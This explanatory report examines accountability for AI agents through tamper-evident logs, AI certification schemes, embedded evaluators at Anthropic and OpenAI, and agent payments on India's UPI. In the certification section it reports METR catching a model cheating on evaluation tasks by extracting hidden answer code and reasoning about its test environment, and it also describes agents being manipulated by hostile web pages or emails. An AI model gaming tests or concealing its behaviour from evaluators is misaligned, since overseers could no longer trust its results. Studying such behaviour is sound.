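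Estonia's most serious recent case became public through the Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether the state obeys the constitution. In July 2025 the Chancellor reported that state agencies had used a system called the enforcement register to obtain bank data without a proper legal basis and without account holders' knowledge. They had sent banks tens of thousands of queries between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*. The Financial Intelligence Unit had obtained about 2,000 full bank statements through the data exchange layer, although the law gave it access only to basic account information. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the unit then suspended such queries.

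A signed message can prove that an agency requested a bank statement, but it does not make the request lawful. Account holders could not see these requests, so they could not complain. The Chancellor had to ask the body that runs the register for information. That September, the finance ministry drafted a law to limit access, but the Chancellor considered it unconstitutional too, according to ERR News' *Justice chancellor*.

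### How long to keep Aadhaar records

Records that help people catch misuse can also reveal a lot about those people. The central authority that runs Aadhaar records every identity check made through it. Its regulations originally let it keep these records for six months and then archive them for five years. In September 2018 a majority of India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme but struck down the five-year archive. The judges considered six months more than enough, except where a court or a pending dispute required the records.

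The two-year logs that organisations using Aadhaar must keep are easier to justify than the central authority's log. A bank's log shows only when a customer dealt with that bank, while the central log covers every organisation the person deals with and could reveal much of their life, even without the content of each transaction.

The shorter limit disadvantages people who discover a problem late. Someone who learns in the eighth month that a fraudster used their identity, or who was wrongly refused food rations after a failed fingerprint check, may find that the central record is gone. Six months is a reasonable compromise for routine identity checks, but it may be too short when an agent has been overpaying by a small amount for a year.

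A log that nobody may alter can still meet deadlines for deletion. Each certificate log accepts only certificates that expire within a certain period, typically six months, and can shut down once they have all expired, as *cas are issuing broken certificates again* explains. A payment operator could likewise start a new Merkle tree each month and delete the oldest one on schedule. Or it could put only hashes in the tree and keep the details elsewhere, where it can delete them.

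Hashes alone do not guarantee privacy, however. If someone knows that a hash represents a payment of at most Rs 2,000 in whole rupees to one of 100 local shops, they can use a computer to try all 200,000 possibilities in about a second. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Deleting that number along with the payment details makes the remaining hash practically useless for recovering them.

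### Horizon and the danger of trusting a log

Between 1999 and 2015, the UK's Post Office prosecuted about 700 people who ran its branches, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls at their branches that many of them could not explain. English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The accused therefore had to find faults in a system whose records and technical staff Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled. The Post Office often did not obtain the more detailed audit data.

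In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions remotely without the branch's knowledge, and that these could look as if the person running the branch had made them. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024, after some of those affected had gone to prison, lost their savings or died.

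A Merkle tree would have helped little with the bugs. It can show that nobody has changed a wrong balance since the software recorded it, and that proof might have made the evidence look even more convincing. Digital signatures would have helped with the remote transactions if the people running the branches had controlled their own keys, because Fujitsu could not then have signed in their name.

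PeerReview, an earlier system for computers that do not trust one another, aimed to provide this kind of protection. Each computer signs its messages and records them in a tamper-evident log, which other computers audit as witnesses. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on identifying which agent caused a harm, describes two guarantees. Auditors can tie any fault they detect to the computer responsible, and a computer that behaved correctly can always defend itself against a false accusation. People accused on the basis of Horizon's records had nothing like the second guarantee. They would have needed their own copies of the records, access to reports of known bugs, and a court willing to doubt the system.

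### What agents change

Chan and colleagues point out that when an agent uses a service that requires a login, the service by default attributes the agent's actions to the user. This identifies someone to contact but does not show whether the user or the agent chose to make a given payment. If the grocery agent pays a fraudster from the user's account, the bank's log may look the same as if the user had paid. The user would then be in much the same position as the people who ran Post Office branches, with a computer record against them and little means of disputing it.

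Agents could have their own keys. In ATI, each log entry identifies the agent that made the request, the model that carried it out, the time, the tool it used and a hash of the details. A signature then prevents anyone from later denying a logged action, as long as nobody has stolen the organisation's signing key. As with consent requests, though, an agent that can approve payments on the user's phone could pass for the user unless the bank requires proof that a person is present.

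Even a correctly attributed entry records what the agent did but not why. A purchase of 40 kilos of rice could result from a misread message, a wedding or a malicious web page. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that developers also log the agent's inputs and reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A payment network never receives most of this, so the developer has to keep it. These records would also contain far more about the household than a list of payments does.

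An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence but can mislead. In tests published by Anthropic in 2025, models that relied on a hint in a question often failed to mention it in their reasoning. Investigators might learn more by running the agent again. *AUDITA* proposes recording the model's fingerprint and the starting value for its random choices, an idea it takes from earlier systems that logged inputs and random choices. If the developer has kept the same model and all the inputs, an investigator could remove the suspicious web page and see whether the agent still buys 40 kilos. This would be better evidence than the agent's explanation, but developers would have to store old models and make their software repeat its calculations exactly.

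The volume of payments also makes the logs hard to review. At 30 seconds per UPI payment and eight hours a day, checking November's daily average of 824 million payments would take about 858,000 reviewers. Checking a random sample of one payment in 10,000 would take only 86. If a fault affected 30,000 payments in a day, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it affected 100, the chance would be about 1%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the problem, which is hard when each payment looks like an ordinary grocery purchase.

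In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) worry that oversight could become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Software can search a log for unusual patterns, but Cloudflare's experience suggests that too many alerts can be nearly as bad as none. Another AI system could read every entry, but one built on the same model as the agent might fall for the same tricks.

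Certificate Transparency and Estonia's tracker partly avoid this problem by letting people check the entries that concern them. A household can easily read five grocery payments a week and knows which shops it uses. As with consent notifications, this works only if the list reaches the household without passing through the agent. It is also poor at catching harms no single household can see, such as an agent steering a million customers towards slightly more expensive brands.

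### AI Chain and logs shared between companies

India's proposed AI Chain would track data and models from the original consent and licence through training and release to each use. iSPIRT's *DEPA AI Chain* describes giving datasets unique identifiers, linking people's data to their consent artefacts, and protecting the record with hash chains and Merkle trees. iSPIRT suggests that each use could produce a signed receipt listing the operation, the time, the model and dataset versions, the responsible operator and a service-specific identifier for the user. The receipts would leave out the user's prompts and the model's answers. An industry body would carry out light audits.

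AI Chain should be good at exposing later changes to records, and it could spare investigators months of arguing over which model version a company was running. It is much weaker at ensuring that the records are complete. iSPIRT acknowledges that companies outside the chain can ignore it. Its volunteers cite Certificate Transparency as a model, but that system works largely because browsers reject unlogged certificates. AI Chain needs someone who can similarly reject unlogged activity. A payment operator could refuse an agent's payment without a valid receipt, but a chatbot that gives bad medical advice may never need a payment network.

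The comparison with certificates also fails because fewer people could read AI Chain's logs. Anyone can search certificate logs because certificates are already public. Receipts that show when a person used a medical or legal AI service are sensitive even without the conversation, so AI Chain would have to restrict access, and fewer people would look for problems. Letting users see their own receipts, as Estonia's tracker does for government data, would restore some of that scrutiny. The Aadhaar ruling is a reason to set a deletion date for receipts from the start.

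iSPIRT sensibly says that the chain cannot establish whether content is true or a model is fair. But it also calls the chain's evidence "indisputable", which after Horizon is a bad word for a computer record. A signed receipt with the wrong model version would be just as tamper-proof as a correct one. Any law that gives these receipts weight in court should also give the accused a right to the underlying logs and the operator's bug reports.

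Logging gets harder when several companies' agents work together. For example, the grocery agent might ask another company's agent to compare prices, and that agent might negotiate with a shop's agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), when an agent delegates a task to another company's agent, both companies need consistent records that refer to each other and state what was delegated. Two such records are much better than one because, if one company deleted an entry, the other's log would probably reveal it unless the companies colluded. *AI Identity* found several formats for these records emerging in April 2026, but none in wide use. According to *AUDITA*, one draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, has only one party write each log and includes no receipts from the other.

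The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping these records coherent. That can work inside one company or on a platform with common rules. The open internet may have no such coordinator because, as Reid and colleagues point out, no central authority governs the agents there. A shared rail can fill part of the gap by giving each payment a reference number that every company must log. The number would connect the household's bank to the shop, but it would not cover the price comparison or the negotiation, which took place before the payment was requested.

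## How AI systems are certified and how well certification has worked

An assessor can test how the grocery agent compares prices and negotiates before anyone uses it. The value of the result depends on what the assessor examined, who chose and paid the assessor, and what happens to a company that fails. AI certification is too new to have much of a record. Pollution audits and medical device certification have longer records, parts of which are bad.

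### One certificate from start to finish

The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The maker of the grocery agent could apply for this certificate.

1. The company defines the scope. This can be the whole business or a single product, so a certificate on the company's website may not cover the grocery agent at all.
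2. The company works out how it meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, on matters such as impact assessments, data quality and event logs. The company can leave out any that it considers irrelevant, if it explains why.
3. The certifier collects evidence in two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and check samples of records to see whether people do what the documents describe.
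4. The certifier has to qualify too. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks its competence and impartiality. ISO writes standards but certifies nobody.
5. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The company has to deal with serious faults first.
6. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires.
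7. If the company stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend the certificate and then withdraw it.

The certificate covers the company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. It sets no minimum standard for how well any product behaves. If the grocery agent orders the wrong thing in 5% of weeks, the company can still pass, as long as it identified this risk, decided that 5% was acceptable and tracks the rate. Certification is still useful, because a company that has to record incidents and name someone to read them will probably notice trouble sooner. But the certificate does not show a household that the agent buys the right groceries.

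### The EU's conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates products more directly. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores creditworthiness or marks exams. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. A grocery agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

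Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. A notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, takes part only in some cases. These include biometric identification, if the provider has not fully applied the official European standards, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment.

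Although the provider has an interest in the result, self-assessment has some force because the authorities can demand the provider's documentation, and a provider that breaks the requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that providers needed, and the EU postponed the duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU's scheme therefore has no results to judge yet.

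The Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace dangerous situations, notice major changes and monitor the systems in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them. The Act does not specifically require hash chains, published roots or copies held by third parties, so a provider could do all the required logging and still be able to edit an old entry without anyone noticing.

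### A scheme made for agents

AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Assessors review policies and try to make the agent misbehave, for example by getting it to leak data or use a tool it should not use. The certificate lasts a year, and the certified company has to repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep it.

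The start-up also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to be strict that most certifiers lack. If it certifies a bad agent and insures it, it may have to pay part of the resulting claims. But it earns money only when companies join, and a strict standard deters some of them. An insurer with enough claims could eventually compare losses from certified and uncertified agents, which would be much better evidence of whether certification works than any description of the tests.

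| Scheme | Who examines | What a pass means | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier the company hires | The company has working procedures for managing AI | Every year, with a full audit every three years |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | The provider | The provider declares that the system meets the Act | Again after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and regulated products | A notified body | An outsider checked the quality system and technical documentation | The certificate lasts up to four or five years |
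| AIUC-1 | An approved auditor and technical testers | The agent met the standard and passed the tests | Tests every quarter, new certificate every year |

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer must have an independent auditor test the software within the year before using it to screen candidates. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

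The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. This is the percentage of the group that the software selects, divided by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. An old guideline used by US federal agencies treats anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the software, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

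For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer uses no such software, has decided its software doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this.

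In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach. State auditors found at least 17 potential breaches among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, but received only two in the law's first two years. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain.

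New York's hiring software law failed more because of its scope and enforcement than because of the audits themselves. India's account aggregators enforced data limits by refusing any request that exceeded them, but New York has no similar check on hiring software. If a large job board had refused to connect software without a current audit, employers would have found it much harder to decide that the law did not apply to them.

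### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors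 could also earn more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants in that group then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of competent auditors was not the usual system's problem.

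The study can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced several at once. Random assignment removed the auditors' fear of losing a customer, but the repeat measurements may have done as much by making it risky to lie. The plants also had a reason to respond because the regulator could close them, a threat that voluntary certificates don't carry.

Tests of AI agents should be easier to repeat than measurements of chimney emissions, because a second assessor can run the same tests on the same version of an agent without a site visit, as long as the developer keeps that version available. But engineers agree on how to measure particulates, whereas two assessors may disagree about whether an agent is easy to manipulate simply because one of them tried more effective attacks.

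### Breast implants with a valid certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants across Europe under a CE mark. The notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel specified in those documents. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world already had PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

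TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test finished implants or examine the business records, which might have revealed what kind of silicone the company was buying. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to do either or to visit unannounced, though it had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. By then the EU had begun to tighten its rules, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

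The PIP case is a warning about certificates that rest on a management system, although few manufacturers commit outright fraud as PIP did. The certifier had approved good documents and a plausible production process, but the factory was making something other than what they described. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who reads a developer's test procedure and never runs the agent would be in a similar position, even with an honest developer, because software can depart from its documentation without anyone intending it.

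### Why agents are harder to certify than implants

A medical implant stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a developer can change an AI agent's model, instructions or tools at any time. Changes outside the agent can also affect what it does. If a supermarket redesigns its website, a grocery agent may start buying the wrong sizes even though its developer has changed nothing.

Behaviour also depends on how parts are combined. A tool that reads email is fairly safe on its own, and so is a tool that pays shops up to a limit. Together they let a stranger persuade the agent by email to pay. If users can switch 20 tools on or off, one model has 2²⁰ possible arrangements, a little over a million. Testing them all at one minute each would take two years, and by then the model would be out of date. The assessor could instead test the 190 possible pairs of tools, which would catch the email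 fraud but miss a fault that needs three tools at once.

More troublingly, some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its examination of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

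The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

- As failures, the time horizon was about 11 hours.
- As successes, it was over 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.
- With those attempts left out, it was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a certifier had set a pass mark of, say, 40 hours, whether the model passed would have depended on a decision about how to count the results.

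METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. It found the bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The cheating was fairly open, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, so METR thought that more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. It said it could become more worried if later models looked much cleaner, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Unlike a clean result for an implant, a clean result for an agent is ambiguous until the assessor knows whether the agent could tell it was being tested.

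PIP knew when the inspectors were coming. Surprise visits are the obvious remedy for a factory, and an assessor could test an agent similarly by mixing test orders in with real ones. This is practical for groceries, where a test order costs little and looks like any other. It is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, because nobody wants to stage them for real.

Another problem is that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Developers may by then have used earlier versions inside the company for months. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that such testing could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, because the incident arose much earlier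 in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it.

### Certifying again after a change, or all the time

A certifier could require a new assessment whenever the agent changes. Under the EU's version of this rule, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Changes the provider described in advance, including those from the system's continued learning in use, do not count.

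The rule is sensible, since correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't require a full assessment. But the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and with AI the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. One new sentence in the grocery agent's instructions, such as "prefer shops that offer us a discount", could matter more than a new model. To leave the provider with less to decide, a certifier could require a short standard test after every change, and a full assessment if the results move by more than an agreed amount.

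Biometric Update's *Center for DPI unveils framework for AI-ready nations* describes a plan from the Center for Digital Public Infrastructure, which advises governments on DPI, to add "AI blocks" to public systems. These are modular units for tasks such as translation or identity verification. The Center warns that the blocks can change their behaviour over time, so a single approval is not enough, and it suggests continuous certification as one approach. It adds that somebody must decide who validates the blocks, against what criteria and with what oversight afterwards. Those are most of the questions a certification scheme has to answer, so the Center has offered a general direction rather than a detailed scheme.

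In a simple version, the certifier might give the grocery agent 1,000 new test orders each week. The agent normally gets 1% of orders wrong, so the certifier expects about ten errors. If it suspends the certificate at 17 errors or more, bad luck alone will trigger a suspension in about 2.7% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If an update doubles the error rate to 2%, the test has about a 78% chance of catching it that week, which is far better than waiting for an annual audit. But if the update makes the agent pay a fraudster once in 100,000 orders, a week's test has only about a 1% chance of including such a payment.

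Continuous tests therefore suit faults that are common and easy to recognise. They also need fresh questions, because a developer that knows the test orders can tune the agent to them, deliberately or not. The certifier also needs a quick way to suspend a certificate and tell the people who rely on it.

### METR inside Anthropic

A third response is to put assessors inside the company, where they can watch training and internal use instead of waiting for a finished product. METR tried a temporary form of this in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from agents working inside those companies. METR reported that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

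On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that the six can use roughly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the models' architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because METR also works with other developers and might leak it by accident, but that it will share such details if they turn out to be important for assessing a risk.

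METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can demand redactions in certain categories agreed in advance, and it makes the final decision on what falls within them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, the company decides what evaluators see and must approve anything they publish.

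These terms were better than the ones the companies had wanted earlier. Two days before the announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators published because they worried about their trade secrets.

METR has already produced findings that a management system certificate would not contain. Anthropic announced such a certificate, under ISO/IEC 42001, in January 2025. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of the company's internal risk report for August and agreed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). But 春夏冬 reports that METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also doubted that the methods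 in the report would reliably have detected a high risk. It wrote the review under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, which the company did not use.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed in November how much a company can redact. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it announced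 in October.

The redactions also apply to legislators. In a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British parliament, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report. White wrote that the missing information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Withholding information that could speed up AI development is defensible, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement much as a bank customer trusts an examiner's, although bank examiners have legal powers.

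Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

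METR's critical October review is some evidence against the idea that it is lenient with Anthropic. METR also takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, apart from free use of the models, so it avoids one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors. The point about authority is harder to answer, because the researchers in Gujarat also stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can decide not to renew the arrangement. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, is closer to the old Gujarat system because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic says the money for evaluations should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet.

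### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company within agreed limits. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

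Apollo Research has the most clearly defined task. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI has framed the work as four claims, one of which is that training did not give models an incentive to do this. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also from Apollo, describes a similar approach in which evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific claims about safety. Unlike most embedded work, the pilot tests claims specific enough to be refuted, and a certification scheme would add a consequence if they were.

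Apollo Research will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

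*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, assesses how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its access includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, which outsiders cannot otherwise test. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

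METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

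Researchers quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

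The restriction on conversations seems more damaging than the lack of access to Slack. PIP's certifier saw what PIP had prepared for it, and an employee who can speak freely is one of the few sources a company cannot prepare. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, but it could protect its secrets by limiting what assessors publish, without controlling whom they meet.

Resident evaluators are also scarce and expensive, so they suit the handful of companies that train the most advanced models. Thousands of smaller companies could build shopping agents on those models, and none of them is likely to host six resident researchers. METR might discover that a model tends to hide its mistakes, which would be useful to every company that builds on it, but it would not discover that one start-up had told its grocery agent to favour shops that pay a commission. Somebody has to test the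 start-up's own agent to find that, and the Gujarat results suggest that the start-up should not choose the tester.

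## AI agents on payment networks

A payment network could make a start-up submit its agent for testing, because it can refuse to carry payments for agents that have not passed. NPCI is designing a system for UPI that could work this way. Some companies already let agents pay over UPI using features that NPCI introduced for other purposes. Google, Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes.

### The protocol planned for UPI

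NPCI's system, which news reports call both the Unified Agent Protocol and the Unified Agentic Protocol, is meant to register and verify AI agents and confirm that each has its user's authority to pay. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) explains that UPI's existing security is designed for people and their phones. When an agent pays, a bank also needs to know whether the agent is legitimate, how far its authority extends and who is accountable if the agent exceeds it. NPCI intends to add these checks without changing how UPI moves money.

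The agents could come from shops, payment apps or general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*. NPCI would check that a payment request was genuine but, as with UPI today, would not know what the customer was buying. 商傳媒's *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (2026), from a Taiwanese news service, describes a registry of approved software and the companies that operate it. The scheme would start with small, frequent purchases such as groceries and might later cover cards and bill payments.

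Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reported on 1 September that NPCI would probably unveil the protocol the following week at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. Payment companies learned on the evening of 9 September, the day before the planned launch, that it had been put on hold. The protocol needs clearance from the Reserve Bank of India, and people familiar with the matter told Business Standard that NPCI would spend the next few months on user protection, liability and governance before seeking approval again.

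No launch had followed by early December. In a speech the Reserve Bank published on 7 December, deputy governor Swaminathan J. was still raising basic questions, such as whether a customer who asks an assistant to analyse monthly spending has also authorised it to move money (IANS, *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks*, 2026).

It is reasonable to settle liability before millions of people let software make their payments. But the delay protects users less than it seems to, because companies can already build agent payments on UPI's older features.

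### UPI Circle and Reserve Pay

The protocol would build on two of those features, according to Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*.

UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, such as a relative. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) describes two versions. In partial delegation, the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. In full delegation, the other person can complete payments alone, up to Rs 5,000 each and Rs 15,000 a month.

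NPCI extended UPI Circle to connected devices and software on 8 October 2025. *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025), by the law firm Khaitan & Co, describes the rules. Software has the same two spending limits and can spend no more than Rs 5,000 in total in the first 24 hours. It can pay only merchants in India. A user can link up to five devices or programs, which together could spend Rs 75,000 a month.

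With Reserve Pay, a customer sets aside, or "blocks", money for one merchant, which can then take several payments from it. Razorpay, an Indian payments company, gives the limit as Rs 10,000 (about $105) for up to 90 days. A customer can have only one active block per merchant, according to javajack's *NPCI Circulars*, a summary of NPCI's rules. NPCI might change the amount and the period for agents, according to Apetrei's report.

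The two features suit different kinds of grocery agent. Reserve Pay fixes the payee, so the agent cannot send the reserved money to a fraudster elsewhere. But to compare prices and buy at any of four shops, the agent would need a separate block of reserved money at each. If a household that spends Rs 2,000 a week reserved that amount at all four, it would tie up Rs 8,000, and the agent could spend it all in one week. A single block of Rs 10,000 at one shop would last five weeks. The user would then have to approve another block, which would be a good time to review the agent's purchases.

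UPI Circle lets the agent choose the shop. That is more useful for finding low prices, but it allows payments to any merchant in India, including a dishonest one. The ban on paying individuals still helps, because a fraudster would first need to get a merchant account.

In October 2025 NPCI, Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot of agent payments through ChatGPT. Bigbasket, an online grocer, was among the first shops, and Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank took part, according to Reuters' *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments*. Users could authorise purchases in advance within a spending limit. Razorpay called the pilot a private beta and "just the first step", according to PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*.

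### Pine Labs' P3P

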